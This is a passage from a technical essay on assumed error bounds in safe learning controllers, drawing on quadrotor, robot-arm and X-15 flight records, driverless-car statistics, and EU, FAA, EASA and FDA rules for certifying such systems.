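Even a prompt and correct alarm helps only if the fallback controller is safe. In Fisac and colleagues' framework, the safe controller and the safe set are derived from the same model and error bound, so if the bound is wrong, both may be wrong. This happened in the fan experiment without the online check, where the quadrotor hit the ground even though the safe controller was active. The early retreat succeeded because it kept the quadrotor in air where the model was still accurate, not because the safe controller could handle the fan's airflow.

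SafeMPC's plan for reaching the backup controller's safe set also depends on the learned model and the assumed B_g. If a monitor detects halfway through a manoeuvre that B_g is too small, the planned return to that set is no more reliable than the manoeuvre.

*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) makes this dependence explicit by collecting the assumptions about the fallback into a design-time certificate that may fail with probability up to η. If η is 2% and the monitor adds a 1% risk, the total risk can be as high as 3%, and a perfect monitor would only reduce that limit to 2%. The value of η has to come from a separate analysis of the fallback.

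Engineers can reduce the dependence by choosing a fallback that needs fewer assumptions. The robot arm in Cao and colleagues' simulations stops and locks its joints, which requires working brakes but no model of the task or the fault. A car can often brake to a halt, although the distance depends on the road surface. A quadrotor cannot simply stop in mid-air, so its fallback has to keep controlling the thrust. That requires at least a rough model of how the motors respond, and a motor fault could invalidate both that model and the learning controller's.

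## Records from hardware trials and deployed systems

Published operating records usually give the number of runs, the number of violations and sometimes a cause. They seldom state the value of an assumed bound, how it was chosen or whether anyone later compared it with the data, all of which an engineer needs to judge the bound. Hardware trials of controllers with a safety proof are also few and short. Adaptive controllers on aircraft have a longer history, and although they had no such proofs, their records show in more detail how an assumption fails.

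### Tuning a quadrotor

Berkenkamp (2019), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, used SafeOpt-MC to tune the controller of a small commercial quadrotor. In each five-second trial, the quadrotor had to move one metre. The algorithm adjusted two gains, within a range that deliberately included values certain to cause a crash. The constraint was that performance must not fall well below the initial controller's. All 30 trials met this constraint, and the final controller responded faster and more smoothly.

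Berkenkamp relied on the kernel alone for these flights and dropped the Lipschitz bound L, because a wrong value makes the search either unsafe or too cautious. He set the kernel's length scale to 0.05, judging that a change of 0.05 to 0.1 in a gain could greatly change performance. He set β to 2, but his formula takes the square root of β, so the band extended only about 1.41σ on each side of the prediction. He fixed these settings before the flights because refitting a kernel to data the algorithm has selected can produce a band that misses the true function.

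Berkenkamp chose β directly, so there is no declared norm bound B to test against the flight data. He could still have counted how many readings fell outside the band predicted before each trial. If the band was well calibrated and allowed for noise, about five of the 30 readings should have fallen outside it. He does not report this count in his account of the flights.

For a different controller, Berkenkamp scored each trial by the quadrotor's tracking error and again used only the score as the constraint. Fast movement gives a good score, so the algorithm classified very aggressive settings as safe. Such settings amplify measurement noise, and the experiment ended in a serious crash. After Berkenkamp added a limit on how fast the quadrotor could rotate, the algorithm stopped exploring before it broke a constraint.

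This can happen even when the bound is correct, and Berkenkamp found the kernel settings conservative for the real quadrotor. A safety proof covers only the constraint that the engineer wrote down. Here that constraint was a limit on tracking error, which did not describe a safe flight, and testing L or B could not have revealed that mistake.

### A robot arm beside a wall

SafeOpt can reach new settings only by expanding from settings it knows to be safe. *GoSafeOpt* (Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues, 2023) introduces a variant that can also jump to a separate safe region. It tries a setting that may be unsafe, monitors the motion and switches to a backup setting if the plant strays too far from states where a backup is known to work.

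They used it to tune three stiffness settings of a seven-joint robot arm that had to follow a path close to a wall. In three runs of 50 trials each, the arm never broke the constraint on its distance from the wall. The final controller was stiffer along the path than the manufacturer's and tracked the path better.

The 150 trials amount to only three independent tests of the method, because each trial depends on the earlier ones in its run. By the zero-failure formula, three runs without a failure support a failure rate per run below 63% at 95% confidence. A version of SafeOpt without the jumps also completed three runs without a failure, so these results do not show a difference in safety.

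Sukhija and colleagues took a range for the kernel settings and β from a simulator, then refined the other settings in controlled experiments on the arm. They acknowledge that the assumptions behind such methods are hard to verify in practice. One assumption is that the arm can move only a limited distance between two measurements, and they suggest estimating this limit by running the initial safe controller. This seems risky, because an initial controller is usually cautious and the limit must also hold for the more aggressive settings the algorithm tries later.

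Sukhija and colleagues learned more about safety from their simulations than from the hardware. In one simulated task, about four of 4,000 trials (20 runs of 200), or 0.1%, were unsafe. They say a larger β would have prevented these violations but slowed the search. In the simulator they could also map the true safe region with a grid search, which was not possible on the real arm.

Other hardware trials, such as Tokmak and colleagues' with an inverted pendulum and Fisac and colleagues' with a quadrotor, are similarly short.

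### The X-15's adaptive controller

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that flew to the edge of space between 1959 and 1968. One of the three aircraft had an adaptive controller, the MH-96, which changed its own gains in flight. A gain determines how far the controller moves the control surfaces in response to an error in the aircraft's rotation. The controller needs a high gain in thin air because the surfaces have little effect there, but the same gain in dense air makes the aircraft unstable.

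NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains how the controller set its gain without air-data measurements. It raised the gain until the control loop began to oscillate slightly, at the edge of instability, and kept the oscillation below a preset size. The designers assumed that the size of this oscillation showed how close the gain was to its limit.

That assumption was partly wrong on every flight. Turbulence, electrical noise and the pilot's own movements could resemble the oscillation, which made the controller lower the gain unnecessarily. Play in the mechanical linkage could also hide the oscillation, so during descent the gain stayed at its maximum for a time after the air had become denser. Engineers could see these errors in the flight recordings, but pilots rarely noticed them. Despite these errors, the aircraft made 64 flights with this controller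 before the accident.

Too high a gain was dangerous because the tail surfaces could turn at no more than 26 degrees per second. If the controller commanded a faster rate, the surfaces lagged, and the lag could sustain an oscillation. The X-15 used the same surfaces for pitch and roll, so an oscillation in pitch could leave no control over roll. NASA reports that the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll on two flights for this reason. Engineers had recognised the problem early in development, but the only functional change to the controller during the flight programme, made before the tenth flight, was unrelated to this problem.

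The accident happened on 15 November 1967. Thompson and Welsh, in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, and Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, reconstruct the flight:

1. One minute after launch, at a height of about 27 km, a motor in a wing-tip experiment began to arc. Electrical noise spread through the aircraft.
2. The noise made the controller lower its gain. When the average gain fell below 60% of its maximum, the controller automatically switched off the small rockets that steer the aircraft in thin air. No cockpit indicator showed this.
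3. The pilot, Michael Adams, switched to manual control of the rockets. He apparently misread an instrument that had two display modes, and turned the aircraft sideways to its direction of flight. It went into a spin at about 73 km.
4. During the spin, large commands and fast rotation masked the oscillation that the controller relied on, and the gain rose to its maximum.
5. The aircraft came out of the spin at about 37 km and descended into thicker air, but the gain did not fall. The tail surfaces began swinging back and forth through 20 degrees at their maximum speed, and Adams lost effective control of pitch and roll. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds later, and Adams was killed.

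The controller's only measure of its own gain failed twice during one flight. Noise first made the gain appear too high, and large commands later hid that it actually was too high. Thompson and Welsh conclude that the system worked as designed, but that the design did not account for this combination of conditions and pilot response.

Reliability figures for the components could not have predicted this. NASA reports a predicted 100,000 hours between functional failures for the controller's electronics. The 65 flights averaged about 12 minutes of free flight each, or about 13 hours in total. Even treated as independent tests under the same conditions, the first 64 flights support only a loss rate below 4.6% at 95% confidence.

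The conditions on the last flight were also new. According to NASA (2015), the wing-tip experiment had flown at lower altitudes without trouble, and its designers assumed it would be safe everywhere. They did not know its motor used a high voltage, which caused arcing in thin air. Barshi and colleagues list the failure to require environmental tests of such equipment as one cause of the accident.

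The data from the aircraft became erratic as soon as the arcing began, and a member of the ground team told the flight controller that Adams was having a control problem. The controller still kept telling Adams that the flight looked good. Almost three minutes passed between the first disturbance and Adams's report that he was in a spin. Barshi and colleagues conclude that the aircraft would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted the mission when the signs were clear.

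### Why small tests can miss a large oscillation

Investigators at NASA later used describing-function analysis to explain the final oscillation. This method approximates a nonlinear part, such as a control surface with a maximum speed, by its response to sine waves of different amplitudes. Jeb Orr, one of the investigators, said that designers who relied only on simulation might not have found the problem.

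Whether a surface can follow a command depends partly on the size of the movement. At its limit of 26 degrees per second, a surface takes about 1.5 seconds to swing through 20 degrees and back. To follow a smooth sine wave of that size and period, it would need a peak speed of 41 degrees per second. A wave one tenth the size, with the same period, needs only 4 degrees per second. An engineer who tested only small movements would see the surface follow every command and might assume that it always would.

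In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky reproduced the circumstances of the 1967 accident in a detailed simulation and proposed an adaptive controller with a proof of correctness. To cover that accident, such a proof must allow for both the limit on how fast the control surfaces can move and the electrical noise.

*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the accident as the first and only fatal one involving an aerospace vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. That is somewhat reassuring, but calculating a failure rate would require knowing how many flights such vehicles have made.

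### NASA's neural-network flights

In 2006, NASA flew a modified F-15 fighter whose controller included neural networks that learned during flight. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) describes tests of whether the networks could compensate for a stuck tail surface. The software held one of the two surfaces still while test pilots flew in formation with another aircraft. Without adaptation, moving the stick to change pitch produced more roll than pitch.

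The networks generally improved the pitch response, but the aircraft became prone to pilot-induced oscillation in roll, in which the pilot's corrections reinforce the motion they are meant to stop. The networks learned by reducing the difference between the aircraft's response and a reference model. The pilots' experience showed that a smaller difference did not always mean better handling, contrary to what the designers had presumed. The learning rule had no term for how a pilot would react to the changed aircraft.

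*Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, by Bomben, Smolka and colleagues, describes how the project protected the aircraft without having to prove that the networks would learn correctly. A separate program, called a floating limiter, checked the networks' commands against a window that moved with them. Slow changes shifted the window, so the networks could rebalance a damaged aircraft. If a sudden change took a command to the edge of the window, the limiter slowed the change, and it switched off the experimental system if the command stayed there. Reaching fixed outer limits triggered an immediate switch-off. Only these outer limits would stop a network that drifted slowly in the wrong direction.

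To prevent the networks from reacting to small errors, Bosworth and Williams-Hayes flew moderately aggressive manoeuvres in a simulator and set the learning threshold at 120% of the errors they observed. This is the same approach as multiplying the largest observed slope by a safety factor, and it has the same weakness if the simulator or the manoeuvres are unrepresentative. Here a threshold that was too low would make the networks adapt unnecessarily, but the limiter would still restrict their commands.

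Engineers also had to bound the forces on the airframe, because a stuck surface makes the other surfaces move in unusual combinations. They calculated these forces with a model and allowed only manoeuvres whose predicted loads stayed within 70% of the design limit, so the true load could be 1.4 times the predicted one without exceeding the limit.

This bound could be measured directly, unlike most in this field. The aircraft carried load sensors, and after flights the engineers compared the readings with the model's predictions and adjusted the model's limits. Bomben and colleagues had wanted to run the model on board as a safety monitor, but the flight computer had too little memory. They later concluded that the model would not have been accurate enough for that role anyway.

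The flights covered only a small part of what such a controller might have to handle. The team chose two combinations of speed and altitude for the failure tests but used adaptation at only one of them in these flights, so the results give no direct evidence of how the networks would perform at the other.

In 2013, NASA tested an adaptive controller for its Space Launch System rocket on an F/A-18 fighter. The controller increases the response of an otherwise fixed-gain system when tracking errors are large and reduces it when unwanted oscillations appear. NASA reports more than 100 test trajectories, including extreme scenarios. Software made the fighter rotate like the rocket, so NASA could test the adaptive algorithm in flight without risking a rocket. How well the tests predict the rocket's behaviour depends on how closely the fighter imitated it.

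### Driverless cars: a good average and an unforeseen closure

Driverless cars have a much longer operating record than any of these aircraft. The case for their safety rests mainly on outcomes, such as crash rates, and not on a theorem with one assumed bound. Fortune (November 2026) reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

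According to the same Fortune article, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026. Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide. It told Fortune that the incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

A car can fail every time it meets a rare situation, such as the closure, and still have a good average. Suppose human drivers would have had 270 injury crashes over the same distance and Waymo's cars had 49, which is 82% fewer. If the cars had also met an unfamiliar type of closure ten times and caused an injury crash every time, their total would be 59, still 78% fewer. If nobody was hurt at the real closure, as Waymo says, an injury count would not include that failure.

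A fleet can also repeat one mistake many times. If the software misinterprets a road closure, every car that arrives may do the same, whereas human drivers differ in what they notice. Millions of miles on ordinary roads are strong evidence about common conditions but do little to rule out this kind of shared error. Evidence about a rare condition depends on how often the cars have encountered it.

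Engineers know what observation would refute a declared Lipschitz bound. A safety case based on outcomes has no single number to refute, so they have to look for unexpected behaviour as well as crashes. For example, a car that enters a closed road without hitting anything gives them more useful information about the safety case than another thousand uneventful trips.

### What the records leave out

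Few operators publish the bounds that their controllers assume. Without them, an outsider cannot run even the simple pairwise test on the operating data. Research papers list their settings more often, but kernel parameters alone do not show whether the resulting band contained the true function on the hardware.

A clean record adds little support for a bound if a wrong bound would probably have produced the same record. If a wrong setting failed in 4% of runs, roughly the average that Fiedler and colleagues measured with β = 2, three runs would all be clean 88% of the time. An engineer who initially gave the setting a 50% chance of being correct, and assumed that a correct setting never fails, should raise that probability only to 53% after three clean runs.

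Near misses would be more informative, but they often go unreported. The two brief losses of roll control on the X-15 are known because NASA recorded its research flights in detail and published the results. If an operator reports only violations, a plant whose fallback controller intervened 200 times in 1,000 runs without a violation has the same record as one whose fallback never intervened. The first plant came close to its limits far more often, or its monitor raises many false alarms.

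Adaptation can also hide faults from the people who would report them. On the X-15, if one of two parallel channels failed, the other could raise its gain to compensate. NASA lists eight component failures that did not affect performance in flight and only maintenance technicians detected. A learning controller that compensates for a worn motor may likewise keep performance steady while the plant moves further from the conditions under which engineers chose the bound. Operators would see this only if they recorded both the plant's performance and how much the controller had adapted.

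## Who checks the bound and who accepts the risk

Few operators publish the bounds their controllers assume, so usually only people with access to the developer's files can check them. In some industries, the law gives an outside assessor that access. The assessor may still never examine the bounds, because the rules rarely mention them.

### One bound on its way from paper to product

Suppose a company sells a robot arm that works next to people in a factory and may move only inside a marked zone. Between shifts, the arm uses LoSBO to retune one controller gain, which ranges from 0 to 1, so that it can work faster. In each trial, the arm runs a full work cycle while sensors record its smallest distance from the edge of the zone. That distance must never fall below 20 cm, and the company assumes that it changes by at most 70 cm per unit of gain. After a reading of 35 cm with a sensor error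 of at most 1 cm, LoSBO may change the gain by up to 0.2. If the distance can actually change by 140 cm per unit of gain, the arm could then come within 6 cm of the edge.

In the paper that introduced LoSBO, Fiedler and colleagues proved a theorem for any valid L, and a reviewer of such a paper checks whether the proof is right. The figure of 70 comes from a control engineer at the company, who may have taken it from a simulator and added some margin. The company then writes a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a product is acceptably safe for a stated use. An assessor reviews the safety case, a regulator or certification body decides whether to accept it, and the factory that buys the arm gets a manual.

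All these people can rely on L without any of them testing it. The reviewers expect the developer to justify L, and the developer may treat the published theorem as sufficient evidence for the whole method. An assessor trained in software may confirm that the code uses the value in the safety case, but this shows only that the two values match. Later the factory fits a heavier gripper, which may change how the clearance depends on the gain, but nobody there knows that the safety case relied on the old gripper.

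### Machinery in the European Union

From 20 January 2027, the arm would fall under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023). Manufacturers may assess most kinds of machine themselves, but the European Parliament's summary of the law, *Regulation on machinery products*, lists six categories that a third party must assess. Two of them involve machine learning: safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that ensure safety functions, and systems of the same kind built into a machine.

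The third party is a notified body, an organisation that a member state has authorised to do such assessments. The manufacturer can have it examine the design and a sample machine, examine every machine, or approve the company's quality system. Examining a sample suits the arm poorly, because arms sold under the same certificate will soon have different gains. They will still share the learning rule and the assumed L, so an assessor would learn more from examining those.

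The words "ensuring safety functions" determine whether an outsider checks L. If LoSBO's safe set is what protects people from the arm, a notified body must assess it. But the company could add a conventional device that cuts the power before the arm gets too close to the edge. The learning software would then arguably no longer ensure a safety function, and the company could assess it without a notified body. This seems reasonable, since a wrong L would then cause unnecessary stops instead of injuries. The device must still act in time, which requires limits on the arm's speed and stopping distance, but a company can measure those much more easily than L.

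The Regulation does not define "self-evolving". In a blog post, Cristal Standards (2025) says it is unresolved whether the term covers models that stop changing before the machine is sold. The arm learns after sale, so it qualifies under either reading.

A machine may legally keep learning after it is sold, under certain conditions. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment and prevent any changes to settings during learning that could lead to a hazardous situation. The machine must stay within its defined task and movement space and be correctable at all times. Its control system must also record data on safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must keep these data available for a year in case an authority asks for them.

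For the arm, whether a new gain could lead to a hazardous situation depends on L. The company therefore cannot show that it meets this requirement without justifying the bound, although the requirements for control systems never mention bounds on model error. SafeOpt's theorem also allows a failure with probability δ, which a strict reading of the rule forbids. The Regulation provides for cases where the state of the art does not allow a manufacturer to meet every objective. The machine must then come as close as possible to meeting them, and the notified body has to judge whether it does.

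The list of documents the manufacturer must prepare doesn't mention such bounds either. It includes design calculations and test results. For autonomous machines whose safety depends on sensor data, it also includes a description of the system's limitations and of how the company developed, tested and validated it. An assessor could ask for L under either heading, but a company could probably complete both without stating L.

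Machines built for temporary research use in laboratories are exempt, and the exemption probably covers much of the hardware researchers have tested these controllers on. A team that turns its method into a product may therefore first deal with an outside assessor just before the first sale.

In July 2026 the European Union amended its AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which takes machinery out of the Act's main regime for high-risk systems. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. This change was contentious for a long time, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* by KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, by the French organisation EUROGIP, predicts that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes. In these requirements,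 the Commission could make manufacturers list every constant assumed in a safety argument.

Technical standards offer little help so far. IBF Solutions, a machinery safety consultancy, describes ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024 as the first basis for developing safety functions that use AI. But the document is a technical report, so it explains risks and methods without setting requirements an assessor could certify against.

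### Aircraft

A regulator must approve an airliner's design before it can carry passengers, so an outside party always assesses any safety-related controller on board. In the United States, Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulations require the designer to show that each system performs its intended function and that any failures are reduced to an acceptable level. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, a 2024 plan with no legal force, explains how the agency intends to apply these regulations to AI.

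The roadmap distinguishes between learned AI, which no longer changes once it is in service, and learning AI, which keeps changing. The FAA expects its existing regulations to be adequate for learned AI if each new version goes through safety assurance. Nobody can approve every version of a controller that changes in flight, so the FAA wants assurance to cover the learning process itself. It treats this as a research topic and suggests that learning AI may need new regulations, for example for active monitoring or recurrent certification. The roadmap does not prohibit learning after approval, but companies have no established way to get an aircraft that does this certified.

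An explicit bound could help with a problem the FAA describes. Aircraft engineers normally derive each detailed requirement from a more general one and can explain the connection, but they cannot do this for a neural network because nobody can trace thousands of weights back to a requirement. With a safety filter, they could start from "the aircraft stays above its minimum height" and use the theorem to derive "the model error changes by at most L". The second requirement is about the aircraft's physics, and the regulator could demand evidence for it as for any other. The FAA's discussion of learned and learning AI does not mention this possibility.

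The most critical functions would need very strong evidence. On large airliners, regulators usually accept a catastrophic failure only if it is expected less than about once in a billion flight hours. Suppose engineers are 99% sure of L, and a wrong L would cause a catastrophe once in 10,000 hours. The remaining 1% doubt then adds one expected catastrophe per million hours, a thousand times the allowed rate. For controllers that rely on an assumed bound, it therefore makes sense to follow the FAA's advice and gain experience first with functions whose failure has only minor effects.

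The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone further towards written rules by proposing detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in its Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07. The specifications are only a proposal and have no legal force. They cover supervised and unsupervised learning, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), and EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to fit them into the rules for each part of aviation.

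EASA also publishes concept papers, which guide applicants but do not bind them. The second issue covers machine learning that assists people or works with them. A proposed third issue (EASA, 2026), open for public comment until 12 August 2026, would add operations with no human present and reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error. Accepting reinforcement learning as a training method would not by itself permit a controller to keep learning in flight.

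Guidance can become legally binding when a regulator writes it into the conditions for a particular project. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *UK special condition trustworthiness of machine learning based systems* draws on EASA's first concept paper in this way. The FAA uses project-specific issue papers for a similar purpose. According to Urban Air Mobility News, the FAA expects applicants to disclose their use of AI early and will be directly involved in such projects. The best time to get a learning controller's L examined may be during this early discussion, when the applicant and the regulator agree on what evidence to provide.

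Two industry bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, have been writing a joint standard for aircraft systems that use machine learning, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on the draft until mid-September 2025. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides for an FAA meeting that August, gave a target publication date of June 2026. The work programme in EUROCAE's *WG-114* includes an analysis of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning, due on 30 June 2027. Companies follow such standards voluntarily, but a regulator can accept them as a way of meeting its rules.

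Another voluntary standard, ASTM F3269, covers runtime assurance on aircraft, where a monitor and a recovery function can contain a complex function that the developer cannot fully verify. If the regulator agrees, the applicant may need less evidence about the learning controller. The assessor then has to examine the alarm threshold and the recovery function, and should check whether either was calculated from the same L.

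### Road vehicles and medical devices

Car makers in the United States certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and no regulator approves the design before sale. UL 4600, a voluntary standard for autonomous vehicles and similar products, requires the developer to write a safety case and have it assessed independently. The developer must also update the safety case when the software changes, so learning after release is possible only if the safety case covers it.

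UL 4600 also calls for safety performance indicators, measurements that show whether the claims in a safety case still hold. For a learning controller, an obvious choice would be the number of observed pairs that contradict L. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, gives similar advice for AI components in road vehicles and is also voluntary. Neither document requires a particular bound on model error. Developers who follow them have to state and justify their own assumptions, and the quality of the result depends on whether the assessor recognises L as one of those assumptions.

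Medical devices have the clearest legal route for changes after approval. Since 2022, US law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a predetermined change control plan together with a device. The FDA's non-binding guidance recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their likely effects. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application. The guidance also covers changes that the software makes automatically. Changes outside the plan generally need a new review if they could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

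Such a plan could cover an insulin pump that learns a patient's response. The pump's model may assume a limit on how strongly blood sugar reacts to a dose, and an illness can change that reaction. The plan could let the pump adjust its doses as long as the readings fit the limit, and require a new review before anyone raises the limit. The FDA's recommendations do not specifically ask for such a limit, so the manufacturer would have to propose it or an FDA reviewer request it. The same approach would suit the factory arm, where the gain could change every night but L could change only after a review.

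### The case for an outside check, and its difficulties

A developer has a reason to choose a small bound, since a larger one slows exploration. An engineer who doubles L for the arm halves every step in the gain, and may have to explain to a manager why the product learns slowly. An outside assessor loses nothing by asking for a larger bound.

The European Union's criteria for compulsory third-party assessment support the same conclusion. A category of machinery with a serious potential risk can require such assessment if, for example, no harmonised standards cover it or the methods for assessing its risks are uncertain. Both conditions currently apply to learned safety functions. But this uncertainty also makes the assessor's work harder, because an outsider has no better method for establishing L than the developer.

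Few people are qualified to do this work. The FAA acknowledges that it cannot rely on its conventional aviation experience for AI, and by 2024 it had hired a chief adviser on machine learning and several certification specialists with AI experience. The Digital Omnibus gives assessors under the AI Act a list of codes for the technologies they are competent to assess, including one for AI systems that learn from their environment. These designations no longer cover machinery, so a notified body could assess the arm without holding that code. It would still have to be competent under the Machinery Regulation, but that competence might be mainly in guards, brakes and conventional software.

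Notified bodies also charge the manufacturers they assess. A body that rejects many bounds may lose customers to a more lenient one, so the member states' authorities have to monitor these bodies. A regulator such as the FAA has less of this problem, but it depends on the applicant for most of the data.

Trade secrecy gives a company little reason to withhold L from a notified body. Under the Machinery Regulation, assessors and authorities must keep commercial information confidential unless disclosure is in the public interest, and an authority can demand the source code of safety software if it needs the code to check compliance. Confidentiality mainly limits what independent researchers and the public can see. A competitor would learn very little from a single number such as 70 cm per unit of gain, so companies could publish their bounds and the results of tests on them while keeping the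 raw logs private.

An assessor can run the pairwise test on 10,000 readings in seconds or minutes of computer time, even though it compares about 50 million pairs. Judging the physical argument for L takes much longer and needs someone who knows the machine. That person need not be an expert in machine learning, because L bounds how strongly the arm responds to its gain, and an experienced mechanical engineer can suggest a load or a worn gearbox that would violate that bound. An engineer can't challenge an RKHS norm in this way, which is a good reason to prefer controllers whose safety depends on a Lipschitz bound when a product needs certification.

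The FAA warns that assurance methods out of proportion to the risk raise costs and keep companies from gaining experience. That is a fair objection to fully reviewing every toy or vacuum cleaner that learns. It is a much weaker objection to reviewing the arm, because a wrong bound there could injure someone and a specialist could examine the main assumption in a few days.

None of these checks transfers responsibility to the assessor. A manufacturer that signs the EU declaration of conformity takes responsibility for meeting the Regulation, even if a notified body has issued a certificate. The FAA similarly holds the designer and the maintainer of an AI system accountable, unless the law assigns responsibility elsewhere. A certificate allows the company to sell the arm, but the company remains responsible for the number 70.

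The operator also has duties, but needs usable information to carry them out. A factory manager cannot monitor L, so the manufacturer has to translate the assumed bound into conditions that people on site can check, such as a maximum load of 5 kg, a list of approved grippers and a date for replacing the gearbox. The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to inform users of remaining risks, including the risk that the bound may not hold above a certain load.

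### An assurance table for the robot arm

Suppose the company also installs a monitor that runs the pairwise test after every trial. If the test fails, the arm stops learning and returns to its original gain. This fallback is safe only if the original gain is still safe, so the operator has to retest that gain after fitting a new tool. The Machinery Regulation requires the notified body's assessment if the learning software ensures a safety function, but it does not prescribe the individual checks. The table shows one workable way to divide them.

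| Claim | Evidence | Who produces it | Who checks it | What triggers a new review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying 20 cm inside the zone protects people nearby | Risk assessment, including how far a person can reach across the line | Manufacturer's safety engineers | Notified body | New task or factory layout; any injury or near miss |
| LoSBO never breaks the constraint if L and the noise limit hold | Published proof | Researchers | Peer reviewers; the notified body confirms that the arm uses the same rule | Any change to the learning rule |
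| Clearance changes by at most 70 cm per unit of gain | Calculation from the arm's mechanics for all permitted loads; pairwise test on the raw logs | Manufacturer's control engineers | Mechanical engineer from outside the company, working for the notified body | A pair of readings that contradicts L; a heavier load; a new gearbox or gripper |
| Distance readings are wrong by at most 1 cm | Calibration against a separate instrument, including worn sensors | Manufacturer before sale, then the operator's technicians | Notified body before sale, then the manufacturer's service staff | Failed calibration; a new type of sensor |
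| The software applies the rule with the stated L and noise limit | Code review; tests with readings just inside and outside the limits | Manufacturer's software team | Notified body | Every new software version |
| The arm rarely or never breaks the constraint while learning | Complete learning sessions on several arms, each counted as one run | Manufacturer's test team | Statistician who did not work on the design | Any violation; conditions that the tests did not include |
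| The original gain is safe | Work cycles at that gain with the heaviest permitted load, with nobody near the arm | Manufacturer before sale, then the operator after each tool change | Notified body before sale, then the operator's safety officer | New tool; a collision; a clearance reading below 21 cm |
| The monitor stops learning when readings contradict L or the noise limit | Tests with deliberately altered readings | Manufacturer's test team | Notified body | A missed contradiction; frequent false alarms |
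| The factory uses the arm within the conditions assumed for L | Records of loads, tools, maintenance and alarms | Operator | Manufacturer at each service; a public authority on request | Use outside the permitted conditions; an alarm that nobody can explain |
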